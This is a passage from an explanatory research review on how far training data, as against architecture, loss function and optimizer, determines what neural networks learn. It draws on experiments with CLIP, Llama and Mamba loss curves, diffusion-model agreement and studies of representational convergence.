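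This experiment changes the labels as well as the loss function, because the caption "A Phone Call at Night" is a different label from "payphone". In a version that comes closer to isolating the loss function, Fang and colleagues replaced the captions with phrases such as "A photo of a payphone", which carry the same information as the class labels. Accuracy on ImageNet was 50.5% with the contrastive loss and 48.7% with cross-entropy, compared with 31.5% with the original captions. The wording of the labels thus affected accuracy much more than the loss function did, but neither improved robustness.

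The researchers also tried the reverse, using images that do make CLIP robust but removing almost all the language. They took nearly 15 million captioned Flickr photos and first trained a network on the photos alone, using a loss that rewards similar vectors for two altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it with cross-entropy on the 11% of photos whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The resulting model, which had no text network, reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet, against 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same photos with full captions. The two models had similar effective robustness.

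Changing the prompts in over a hundred tests produced no real gain in robustness, and several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet alone had little or none. That left the distribution of training images as the main cause of robustness. The evidence is strong because the researchers changed the loss while keeping the same images, and also changed the images while keeping the same method. But it covers only one property of image classifiers, and many of the models were not very accurate.

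### What later image experiments added

Fang and colleagues did not vary the architecture much, and relied on CLIP's developers for evidence that it made no difference. Feuer and colleagues tested the effect of architecture directly with JANuS, a collection covering 100 ImageNet classes in which every image has both a class label and a caption. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on ordinary ImageNet photos and the average percentage across four sets of unusual or difficult ones.

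| Training images | Convolutional network, ordinary | Convolutional network, unusual | Transformer, ordinary | Transformer, unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 120,000 from ImageNet | 87.0 | 42.4 | 71.3 | 25.6 |
| These plus images from OpenImages | 90.4 | 51.1 | 78.5 | 32.5 |
| These plus images from LAION instead | 90.1 | 57.0 | 78.7 | 37.6 |
| About 1.2 million from JANuS | 90.8 | 65.5 | 82.3 | 46.4 |
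| About 1.2 million from ImageNet | 95.6 | 50.5 | 94.2 | 47.4 |

In the second, third and fourth rows, where only the data changes, the convolutional network's score on unusual photos rises from 51% to 66%, while its score on ordinary ones stays between 90% and 91%. The network did better on ordinary photos and worse on unusual ones when trained on 1.2 million images from ImageNet than when trained on the same number from JANuS, though with ImageNet it also had to learn 1,000 classes instead of 100. In that last row, the two architectures have similar scores on ordinary photos, and their scores on unusual ones differ by only three points.

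Architecture still made a difference in some cases. A newer transformer recognized 37.8% of sketches, compared with 12.4% for the standard transformer trained on the same 120,000 images. The newer one was only nine points more accurate on ordinary photos, so better overall accuracy seems unlikely to explain the whole gain.

Feuer and colleagues confirmed that the caption-based loss did not improve robustness when the images were the same, and found that it was a disadvantage with larger datasets. A convolutional network trained with cross-entropy on 2.4 million JANuS images was about as robust as a CLIP model with the same type of image network trained on 400 million. The loss, or the labels that go with it, may therefore matter more than the earlier experiments suggested, but the advantage would lie with cross-entropy rather than with the caption-based loss, as CLIP's success had seemed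 to imply.

### Loss-to-loss curves in language models

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, applied the same method to language models, with loss in place of accuracy. They analyzed more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The models they trained themselves had up to about 420 million weights and used two very different architectures, Llama and Mamba. Llama is a transformer, while Mamba is a state-space model, which reads text by updating a fixed-size summary and so has trouble copying long passages. The three training corpora were FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), C4 (cleaned general web pages) and a version of The Pile (a mixture of many kinds of text) without its copyrighted parts. The researchers also varied the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), the model size, the length of text the model could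 process at once and the optimizer settings. They added released models with up to 20 billion weights.

For each checkpoint they compared its loss on one body of text, $L_x$, with its loss on another text or a benchmark, $L_y$. As training continues, both losses usually fall, and the checkpoints trace out a curve close to a shifted power law:

$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_{x|p})^{\kappa} + E_{y|p}$$

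The two $E$ terms are the lowest losses that this kind of model could reach on $x$ and $y$ after unlimited training on corpus $p$. They shift the curve, while $K$ and $\kappa$ set its steepness and shape. With invented values of $E_{x|p}=2$, $E_{y|p}=3$, $K=2$ and $\kappa=0.5$, a model whose loss on $x$ is 3 has a loss of 5 on $y$. If further training lowers its loss on $x$ to 2.25, its loss on $y$ falls to 4.

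Suppose a researcher changes the architecture and trains again. If the new checkpoints fall on the old curve, the new architecture may have changed how quickly the model reaches a given loss, but it has not changed the relationship between the losses on $x$ and $y$. If they form a new curve, models with the same loss on $x$ perform differently on $y$, so the change has affected what the model learned.

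Changing the corpus moved the fitted curve much more than the other changes did. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the area between the curves fitted before and after each change, over a range of 2 bits per byte, a unit that allows for tokenizers that cut text into pieces of different lengths. The area was 0.22 when they changed the corpus, 0.02 when they changed the architecture, size, context length or optimizer settings, and 0.01 when they changed the tokenizer. Averaged over the range, the gap was 0.11 bits per byte for the corpus and about 0.01 or less for each of the others.

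This comparison is fairer than one between a new corpus and a small adjustment to the optimizer, because replacing a transformer with a state-space model is a drastic change of architecture, while the three corpora are all large collections of mostly English text. Removing duplicate documents from The Pile, a smaller change to the data, moved the curve only slightly.

Direct comparisons of Llama and Mamba show the same pattern. These models have about 420 million weights and had processed about 8 billion tokens. The losses on ARC-Easy (school science questions) and MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) count only the text of the correct answer.

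| Corpus | Model | Loss on own corpus | ARC-Easy loss | MMLU loss | Average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 5.27 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 5.73 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 6.07 | 4.51 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 5.96 | 4.46 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 6.34 | 5.04 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 6.25 | 5.33 | 4.78 |

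On MMLU, switching the corpus from C4 to FineWeb-Edu lowers the loss by about 3, while switching the architecture changes it by at most 0.3. The losses in the third column are comparable only within a corpus, because some corpora are harder to predict than others even for a perfect model. The architectures still differ in how well they transfer, since Llama and Mamba have equal training losses on FineWeb-Edu but Llama's loss on ARC-Easy is 0.46 higher.

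The study supports the weak version of the claim, but its scope is narrow. Every language model used next-token cross-entropy, so the study can't show whether a different loss function would have mattered. Most comparisons also involved small models. Mamba trained on FineWeb-Edu never did better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, even though its loss on those questions followed a smooth curve. Averaging over benchmarks also hides differences between models, since two models can give the right answers the same probability but make different mistakes, differ in tone or refuse different requests.

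Some released models also deviated from the expected curves. Another group's 1.7-billion-weight Llama models, trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4, did not line up with the Llama models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues had trained on the same corpora. The released models used weight tying, in which the same table of numbers converts input tokens into vectors and scores possible next tokens. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggested that weight tying might explain the difference but did not test this. If they are right, a fairly small change in architecture can move the curve.

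A smooth relation between losses also doesn't guarantee that test scores are predictable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that scores on particular tasks closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the setup could alter the trend completely. Data could still be the main influence on a curve, but these results are a problem for the middle version of the claim, which requires a prediction before training.

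### How fast a model learns and what it learns

Architecture and optimizer strongly affect how much data and compute a model needs to reach a given loss, even if they have little effect on what it can do at that loss. Two models on the same curve can therefore be at different points along it after training with the same data and compute.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained more than 1,500 small transformers on FineWeb-Edu, some with normalization (a step that rescales the numbers passing through the model) before each main computation and some with it afterwards. Putting it first made the models easier to tune and gave a lower loss for the same amount of computing, at least over the sizes tested. But models with equal loss had similar scores on simple multiple-choice tests wherever the normalization was, so its position affected the computing needed to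 reach a given loss much more than the abilities of models at that loss.

Comparing architectures properly takes a lot of tuning. Lourie and colleagues needed 256 combinations of settings at each model size to estimate accurately how the loss fell as models grew, and 4 or 16 were too few to show the trend reliably. A researcher who tries only a few settings for each architecture may rank the architectures largely by luck. Comparing models at equal loss reduces this risk, because poor tuning mostly leaves a model at an earlier point on the same curve.

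Lee, Basil and colleagues studied how the optimizer affects training speed in *Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling* (September 2026). They trained a single layer to copy the outputs of another, fixed layer, using new examples at every step. They split the loss into two parts. One comes from the network's lack of confidence and shrinks as its weights grow. The other comes from weights that point in the wrong direction. Over $t$ training steps, the two parts fall roughly as $t^{-\alpha_r}$ and $t^{-\alpha_t}$, respectively.

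For plain stochastic gradient descent, both exponents were close to one third. For Adam, a widely used optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, they were 0.48 and 0.08. Adam thus reduced the first part of the loss faster and the second much more slowly. Across seven optimizers, the exponents approximately satisfied

$$2\alpha_r + \alpha_t = 1$$

The researchers' theory gives the exponent for the best loss attainable with $D$ examples as $(2\alpha_r+\alpha_t)/3$, which is one third whenever this relation holds. Their measurements agreed with this: with well-chosen settings, the loss fell approximately as $c\,D^{-1/3}$, so eight times as much data roughly halved it whichever optimizer they used. The constant $c$ depended on the optimizer, so one can still outperform another in practice.

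Optimizers with very different training dynamics got the same proportional benefit from extra data once they were tuned, which supports part of the distinction. But Lee and colleagues measured only loss, in a single-layer network, so their experiments can't show that two language models with equal loss have equal abilities.

*Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW, a common version of Adam, with a newer optimizer called Muon on larger language models. Muon reached a pretraining loss 0.029 lower and improved average benchmark accuracy by 2.3 points. But the two optimizers gave almost the same curve when the researchers plotted benchmark loss against pretraining loss, so Muon's advantage came from its lower pretraining loss.

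### Equal loss with different abilities

Nexus, the method Chen and colleagues proposed, is an exception. They reasoned that a model can reach the same average loss either with weights that compromise between data sources whose best weights are far apart, or with weights that are close to the best weights for every source. In the second case, the best weights for a new but related task are more likely to be nearby, so the model should do better on that task.

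Finding the best weights for every source during training would be far too slow. Nexus instead encourages updates that help with one batch of text to help with others too. It makes a temporary copy of the model, updates the copy after each small batch, and then passes the total change to an ordinary optimizer. Mathematically, this approximately minimizes

$$\sum_i L_i(\theta) - c\sum_{i\ne j}\cos(\nabla L_i,\nabla L_j)$$

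where $L_i$ is the loss on one batch or source, $\nabla L_i$ is its gradient (the direction in which that loss rises fastest), and $c$ controls the strength of the extra term. The cosine is highest when two gradients point the same way. The data and the cross-entropy loss on each example stay the same.

The researchers tested this on models with 3 billion weights. In the table, each pair of numbers shows the results for AdamW alone and then with Nexus. GSM8K and MATH are sets of math problems. WSD and cosine are schedules for shrinking the training steps.

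| Training run | Pretraining loss | Average benchmark loss | Average accuracy (%) | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSD schedule | 1.606 / 1.602 | 1.633 / 1.601 | 37.1 / 40.3 | 44 / 59 | 32 / 40 |
| WSD schedule, twice the tokens | 1.591 / 1.588 | 1.623 / 1.593 | 38.0 / 41.7 | 54 / 62 | 33 / 33 |
| Cosine schedule | 1.526 / 1.528 | 1.572 / 1.541 | 41.0 / 43.4 | 60 / 59 | 32 / 41 |

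The most striking result, a 15-point gain on GSM8K, disappears with the cosine schedule, and the gain on MATH disappears with more training tokens. The averages are more convincing because in all three comparisons benchmark loss falls by about 0.03 and accuracy rises by two to four points, with almost no change in pretraining loss.

The explanation is less well supported than the result. The researchers measured how far the trained weights were from the best weights for each of five benchmarks. With Nexus, the distance was only slightly smaller for four benchmarks and no smaller for the fifth, a set of programming problems. On GSM8K, where accuracy rose most in the first comparison, the pretraining and task gradients were less similar with Nexus than with AdamW alone.

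An effect of this size does little to threaten the weak version of the claim. In the Llama and Mamba experiments, changing the corpus changed average benchmark loss by as much as 0.9, although those experiments used other benchmarks. But average loss is a coarse measure of behavior. Llama and Mamba differed by 0.16 on FineWeb-Edu, which looked small beside the effect of the data, while in Chen and colleagues' models a difference of only 0.03 accompanied a difference of several points in accuracy.

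The average gain rose from 0.8 points at 130 million weights to 3.2 points in the largest model, although Betker's claim about sufficiently large networks might lead one to expect it to shrink. Doubling the training tokens did not remove the effect.

The corpus was identical with and without Nexus, so nobody could have predicted the difference in results from the data alone. A defender of the claim could still reply that Nexus works like a change of data. When Chen and colleagues raised the share of mathematics in the corpus from 10% to 70%, the gain from Nexus shrank in mathematics and grew from 1.1 to 5.8 points in general knowledge. They suggest that Nexus helps most with subjects that are rare in the corpus or hard to learn, much as adding examples of those subjects might.

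## How far different networks trained on the same data converge

If training data determines what a network does, two networks trained on the same data should behave the same way, even if their architectures or seeds differ. Networks with the same average loss can still produce different outputs, so comparing their outputs on the same input is a stricter test than comparing their losses. Image generators, the subject of Betker's claim, allow an unusually direct version of this test.

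### How two image generators can start from the same noise

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. The training program takes a clean picture $x$, adds random noise to every pixel to get $y$, and trains the network to recover $x$ from $y$, with squared error as the loss function. The mean minimizes average squared error, so the best possible network outputs the average of all the clean pictures that could have produced $y$, weighted by how likely each is given $y$. For a portrait, this average is a blurred face when there is a lot of noise and almost the original when there is only a little.

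To make a new picture, another program, the sampler, applies the network many times:

1. The sampler fills a picture with pure noise.
2. The network estimates the clean picture behind the noise.
3. The sampler moves the current picture a small part of the way toward that estimate.
4. Some samplers then add a little fresh noise.
5. The sampler goes back to step 2, often hundreds of times, until almost no noise is left.

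All the randomness enters in steps 1 and 4. Researchers can therefore reuse the same noise with another network, so any difference between the two pictures comes from the networks. A deterministic sampler skips step 4, so the starting noise alone determines which picture a given network makes.

There is a theoretical reason to expect agreement. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and $p_\sigma$ is the distribution of noisy pictures, the move in step 3 follows

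$$\nabla_y \log p_\sigma(y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x \mid y] - y}{\sigma^2}$$

The left-hand side, called the score, is the direction in which the probability of a noisy picture increases fastest. It depends only on the distribution of clean pictures and the amount of noise. Two networks that learned the ideal denoiser for the same distribution would therefore turn the same noise into the same picture, even if their architectures differed.

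In practice networks learn from a finite dataset, and sampling with the ideal denoiser for a finite dataset reproduces the training pictures. The denoiser's estimate is a weighted average of the training pictures $x_i$, with weights proportional to $e^{-\|y-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $y$ is the current noisy picture and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Suppose the two nearest training pictures lie at squared distances of 4 and 5 from $y$. When the noise variance is 1, they get 62% and 38% of their combined weight. When it has fallen to 0.05, the nearer one gets 99.995%, and the sampler ends up reproducing it. Two networks that minimized their loss perfectly on different datasets would therefore produce different pictures, because each would copy from its own dataset.

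### Agreement between image generators

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, trained pairs of networks on 80-by-80-pixel face photographs. Both networks in a pair had the same convolutional architecture, a U-Net, but shared no training photographs, and the researchers removed near-duplicates. With up to 100 photographs each, the networks produced near-copies of their own training photographs, so their outputs differed. With 1,000, they produced training photographs with distorted patches. With 100,000, the two networks turned the same noise into nearly identical faces that did not resemble photographs in either training set.

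The size of the networks helps explain the change. Each had 7.6 million weights, enough to store the 640,000 pixels in a hundred photographs of this size but not the 640 million in a hundred thousand. With the larger set, a network has to learn something the photographs have in common. Networks trained on that set removed noise just as well from new photographs as from the ones they had trained on.

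The same thing happened with pictures of bedrooms and with a smaller convolutional network with 700,000 weights. The agreement wasn't perfect. In one example, two networks started from the same noise, followed similar paths for about half the process, and then moved toward different faces.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues also scrambled the pixels of every face image in the same way. The scrambling loses no information, since anyone who knows the order can undo it, but networks trained on the scrambled images removed noise much less well. Fast learning from ordinary photographs therefore depends partly on the architecture, because convolutional networks process neighboring pixels together and neighboring pixels in photographs are related.

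*The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, first released in 2023) compared seven diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, the same small photographs as in the random-label experiment. The models differed in architecture (including U-Nets and a transformer), loss function, the way training added noise, sampler, and whether they had learned from scratch or from another model. Each pair of models generated images from the same 10,000 starting noises, using deterministic samplers. Two images counted as a match if a program that detects copied images rated their similarity above 0.6. Even the least similar pair of models matched on about 70% of the noises.

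In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained one diffusion model on pictures generated by another. The new model was trained without the noise that had produced each picture, yet it matched the original on 80% of noise inputs. This is strong evidence that a model can learn another model's rule for turning noise into pictures from the pictures alone.

Different networks also agreed when the training set was very small, but only because they had all come close to the copying formula and so copied the same photographs. Agreement fell for datasets of intermediate size and rose again once the models could produce new pictures.

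Zhang and colleagues report several cases where agreement is weaker or absent. Some diffusion models take a class label, such as "plane", along with the noise. These models agreed with one another when given the same label, but they agreed with unlabeled models only if the label fit what the unlabeled model would generate. When the task was to fill in a missing part of a photograph, U-Nets still agreed with other U-Nets and transformers with other transformers, but U-Nets and transformers agreed noticeably less with each other. The researchers suspect that the half-finished pictures in this task are unlike anything in the training data.

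Zhang and colleagues also found little agreement within two other families of image generator, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and variational autoencoders (VAEs), which turn a list of random numbers into a picture in a single pass. They took this as a sign that these models had failed to learn the data's distribution. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2026) offers an explanation that does not require such a failure. A GAN can assign random numbers to pictures in any way that gives the right mix of pictures overall. Rotating the space of random numbers changes which numbers produce which picture but not the overall mix, so training does not favor one assignment over another. Diffusion training fixes the assignment, because the score determines the whole path from noise to picture.

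If that is right, two GANs can make different pictures from the same random numbers and still have learned the same distribution. These experiments also can't test the part of Betker's claim that says autoregressive sampling produces the same images as diffusion, because an autoregressive model makes a long series of random choices and has no starting noise to match.

### How much the mean and covariance explain

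Wang and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with U-Nets and transformers, using two non-overlapping sets of 30,000 small face photographs. All four networks made similar pictures from the same noise. The researchers then asked how much of this a far simpler model could reproduce.

Their simple model uses only two statistics of the training pictures. One is the mean, $\mu$, which is the average picture. The other is the covariance, $\Sigma$, which records how much each pixel varies and how each pair of pixels varies together. The best denoiser that is linear, meaning that it only adds up pixel values with fixed multipliers, is

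$$D(y) = \mu + \Sigma(\Sigma+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}(y-\mu)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The formula pulls a noisy picture toward the average picture, by an amount that depends on the kind of variation. Suppose the brightness of the background has a variance of 400 across the training photographs, some fine skin texture has a variance of 25, and the noise has a variance of 100. The denoiser keeps 400/500, or 80%, of the background's departure from the average, and 25/125, or 20%, of the texture's. It treats the rest as noise.

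Applying this denoiser at every step produces a picture that is approximately $\mu + \Sigma^{1/2}z$, where $z$ is the starting noise, rescaled to have a variance of 1. This is the average photograph plus the noise reshaped by the covariance. Two random samples of 30,000 photographs have almost the same mean and covariance, so the formula gives almost the same picture for both. Those pictures look like the ones the deep networks made, but are worse around edges.

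This is good evidence for the middle version of the claim. Someone with the training photographs could compute $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ before training any network and use them to predict much of what a U-Net or a transformer would draw from a particular noise sample. No one reading through the dataset would think to report these two statistics.

Wang and colleagues checked the explanation by training networks on groups of photographs that differed systematically. They sorted the faces along one of the main directions in which the photographs vary and took 3,000 each from the bottom, middle and top. Networks trained on these groups produced markedly less similar pictures than networks trained on random groups of the same size, and the same was true with groups of 10,000. The groups shared no photographs in either kind of split, so the difference must come from the statistics of each group.

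Their theory also describes what happens when there are too few photographs to estimate the covariance well. On average, the linear denoiser then behaves as if the noise had a larger variance, $\kappa$, than its true variance $\sigma^2$. With $d$ pixels and $n$ photographs, $\kappa$ is the solution of

$$\kappa - \sigma^2 = \frac{d}{n}\,\kappa\,\mathrm{tr}\big[\Sigma(\Sigma+\kappa I)^{-1}\big]$$

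where tr is the average of the matrix's diagonal entries. In the simplest case every pixel varies independently with a variance of 1. If the noise variance is 0.1 and there are as many photographs as pixels, $\kappa$ comes to 0.37, and the denoiser keeps 73% of each pixel's departure from the average when it should keep 91%. With ten times as many photographs, $\kappa$ is 0.11 and the denoiser keeps 90%. In real photographs, where some directions vary far more than others, the error is greatest for fine detail. Networks trained on a few thousand faces did draw smoother faces, closer to the average one, as the theory predicts.

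The linear account leaves a lot unexplained. Pictures closer to its prediction were more alike across the two training sets, but the correlation was only 0.244, so closeness to the prediction accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement from one noise sample to the next. The deep networks also differed from each other much more than the theory predicted. The comparison is fairly insensitive to finer differences, because layout, lighting and background dominate a pixel-by-pixel measure, and two portraits could match on all of these but have different expressions.

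A November 2026 workshop paper by Emmerling, Günther and Kappel, *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, complicates the earliest result, the 2023 face experiment. The sampler in that experiment adds fresh noise at every step, and Kadkhodaie and colleagues had given both networks the same fresh noise as well as the same starting noise. Emmerling and colleagues took those trained networks and varied the two kinds of noise separately. They compared the pictures by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures and about 0 for unrelated ones. When the fresh noise was the same, the average similarity was 0.93 with the same starting noise and 0.89 with different starting noise. When the fresh noise differed, it was 0.02. Replacing the fresh noise in the first or last fifth of the process had less effect than replacing it in the middle.

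So the starting noise hardly mattered in that sampler, although most descriptions of the experiment emphasize it. Emmerling and colleagues also got very similar pictures from two networks trained on only 500 butterfly photographs each, far fewer than the face networks had needed. Adding the same random noise to both networks' pictures hundreds of times during sampling evidently makes the pictures more alike, so the 2023 experiment probably overstated how closely the networks themselves agreed. Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using deterministic samplers, which add no fresh noise.

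### Comparing networks from the inside

Most networks do not generate pictures from noise, so researchers often compare their internal representations instead. A representation is the list of numbers that a layer computes for a given input. Two networks' lists usually have different lengths, and the tenth number in one does not correspond to the tenth number in the other. Measures of representational similarity therefore compare relations between inputs. For example, if one network computes similar lists for photographs of a wolf and a husky, researchers check whether the other network does too.

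Mutual nearest neighbors is a measure that finds the $k$ inputs closest to each input in each network and takes the share that both networks have in common. If $k$ is 10 and the two networks share three of a wolf photograph's nearest neighbors, the photograph's score is 0.3. The overall score is the average over all inputs. The measure is local and ignores how far away the neighbors are.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a global measure. For each network it makes a table of the similarities between all pairs of inputs, $K$, and subtracts the averages. The score is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

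$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{\langle K_A,K_B\rangle}{\|K_A\|\,\|K_B\|}$$

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks differ in architecture, training objective and type of data. Part of their evidence came from comparing vision models with language models. They gave pictures to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model, then measured whether pictures that were neighbors in the vision model's representation had captions that were neighbors in the language model's. The better the language models were at language, the more similar their representations were to those of the vision models.

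### The dispute over what converges

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that larger models get higher similarity scores even if they have nothing in common. One reason is width, the number of values in a representation. When the width is much larger than the number of inputs, unrelated inputs all end up at nearly right angles to one another. Each network's table of similarities between inputs then has large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so two such tables look alike whatever the networks have learned. For purely random representations of width $d$ and $n$ inputs, CKA is roughly $(d/n)/(1+d/n)$. In the original comparisons, which used 1,024 picture–caption pairs, $d/n$ ranged from 0.19 to 8. Over that range, the CKA of two random representations of equal width would rise from about 0.16 to about 0.89. The chance level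 for mutual nearest neighbors is $k/(n-1)$, which is about 1% for ten neighbors and does not depend on width.

Depth has a similar effect. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so their highest score is likely to be higher by chance alone.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so they no longer match their pictures, then repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. They do this many times and set the new zero at the score that only 5% of shuffled runs exceed. If the real score is 0.5 and this threshold is 0.4, the corrected score is (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

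Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbors stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the overall geometry, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

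In September, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changes two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbors is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, they built a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it links all the inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the connected network with the smallest total length, and then counts the links that two models' trees share. After the same correction, this score also generally rose with model size.

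They then tested whether shared links also had similar lengths, weighting each link by $e^{-|\log r|/\tau}$, where $r$ is the ratio of its lengths in the two models. A smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter. The table shows how much of the original score remained.

| $\tau$ | Weight of a link that is 10% longer in one model | Local score remaining | Global score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
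| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Scores necessarily fall under a stricter test, so the drop in the table is not very informative by itself. The more informative result is that scores also rose less with model size as the test became stricter. By this measure, better models agree more about which inputs belong together but not much more about how far apart they are, either locally or globally.

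In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) criticized both papers in *From Plato to Aristotle*. One paper's supposedly global measure compared models' minimum spanning trees, which always link each input to its nearest neighbor. Such links made up about 88% of those the trees shared, so the measure mostly counted shared nearest neighbors. Shi and colleagues also object to how Gröger and colleagues correct for choosing the best pair of layers, because the highest shuffled score can come from different layers than the highest real score, and its chance level grows with the number of dimensions a model really uses. For one family of language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, halfway through the network or at the end, the corrected CKA trend kept its original sign. They conclude that global convergence is still an open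 question.

Shi and colleagues also discuss *Back into Plato's Cave*, a 2026 study by Koepke and colleagues in which neighbor overlap fell sharply on much larger sets of inputs. Ten neighbors are the closest 1% of 1,000 inputs but the closest 0.01% of 100,000, so keeping the number of neighbors fixed makes the test much finer on a larger set. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbors along with the number of inputs, the overlap stayed nearly stable in the cases they checked. The models therefore seem to share coarse groupings more than fine ones. None of these studies refutes the finding that neighbor overlap between vision and language models, at a fixed number of inputs, grows as the models improve.

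Even a high similarity score does not show that training produced the similarity. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems, then repeated the comparison with untrained, randomly weighted versions. Training made the models less alike, lowering their average CKA from 0.864 to 0.612. Raw CKA is unreliable with so few inputs, for the reason Gröger and colleagues give, but the neighbor overlap, which has a chance level below 1% here, also fell from 0.592 to 0.435. All the models are transformers, which evidently give related texts related representations even before training.

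This weakens the argument that similar representations prove that data makes networks converge. It matters less for comparisons between vision and language models. A picture and its caption share no pixels or words, so it is hard to see how two untrained networks could group pictures and captions in the same way.

Usama and Chang also found that similar representations need not lead to similar behavior. Pairs of models had a higher CKA on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906). The average CKA was 0.875 in the layers before a model's internal state began to indicate whether its answer would be correct, and 0.274 in the later layers. The models were much more alike in how they represented a problem than in how they used that representation, and people who want to predict behavior care mostly about how it is used.

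### What makes representations similar

If data were the main cause of similarity, networks trained on the most similar data should resemble each other most. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) tested a related question: whether pairs of models that are relatively similar on one set of test images, such as photographs of flowers, are also relatively similar on another, such as medical scans. They measured the CKA between every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 test sets. The correlation between the similarities on two test sets averaged 0.756 but varied widely.

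The models' training objective predicted this consistency better than their architecture or size did. Self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, had the most consistent pattern of similarities. The pattern was least consistent between models trained on captions and models trained on class labels. The models most similar to one another, however, were those trained on captions, whatever their architecture.

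These results can't show whether the objective or the data matters more, because the two varied together in the models available. No caption-trained model had learned from ImageNet, only caption-trained models had learned from the very largest collections, and every model trained on the larger version of ImageNet had used class labels. Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge this overlap. They also grouped training data mainly by size, which is a poor guide to its content, and found in a separate analysis that less diverse training data did affect consistency. As in the CLIP experiments, replacing class labels with captions changes the data as well as the objective.

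Mahner and colleagues compared 162 models in 2026 and found that no single factor accounted for how similar they were. Twenty-five of the models had the same architecture and training images, but they still differed according to the task they had learned. This better-controlled comparison shows that the images alone do not determine a network's representations. It does not isolate the effect of the loss function, because changing the task usually changes the labels too.

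In 2024 Conwell and colleagues measured how well the representations of different vision networks predicted activity in the human visual cortex. They compared the effects of architecture, task and what they call the visual diet, the set of images a network learns from. Diet had the largest and most consistent effect. Networks that predicted brain activity equally well could still have clearly different representations.

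### What agreement across different datasets supports

The agreement between diffusion models supports the view that a network's behavior depends on the distribution its training photographs come from rather than on the particular sample, provided the sample is large enough. In the most famous results, networks agreed even though they had no training photographs in common. If their behavior depended on the particular photographs, they should have disagreed, as they did when each had only 100. People often cite the agreement between diffusion models as evidence that a model is its dataset. The seven-model comparison is consistent with that claim, since its networks learned from the same photographs, but the results from networks with no shared photographs are evidence against it.

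The uneven splits support the same conclusion. Networks trained on faces from opposite ends of the sorted order disagreed more than networks trained on random groups. In both cases the groups had no photographs in common, but the sorted groups also differed in distribution.

Even here, the data can't fully explain why networks converge. Two networks that produce the same new face must both have avoided simply copying their training images, and in the same way. This is partly due to limited capacity and partly to the inductive bias that made ordinary faces easier to learn than scrambled ones. U-Nets and transformers presumably share enough of this bias for photographs, since their outputs mostly agree. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two networks with the same bias can make the same error.

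The Platonic Representation Hypothesis offers even less straightforward support for the claim that data determines the model. Strictly speaking, pictures and captions come from different training data distributions. If vision and language models converge anyway, the cause must be something that both kinds of data reflect, such as which things in the world resemble each other. The more completely models converge despite having different data, the less the choice of data can explain about any of them. Complete convergence would refute the weak version of the claim, because changing the data would make no difference.

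No result so far comes close to complete convergence. Changing the corpus still shifted the curves of Llama and Mamba, and vision and language models agree mostly on coarse groupings. A network can learn that wolves are like dogs from almost any large collection of text, but its knowledge of school science depends on which collection it was trained on.

The experiments with separate samples also average over hundreds or thousands of noises, so their results mostly reflect what is common in the data. If a corpus were divided in half, a few unusual documents would probably end up in only one half. Models trained on the two halves could then behave differently when asked about the subjects of those documents, and still look almost identical on average.

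## Whether a model behaves as its training data depicts

Networks that agree with one another may still all behave in a way nobody foresaw. To predict a model's behavior from its training data, people need a rule for inferring one from the other.

### A rule for predicting language models

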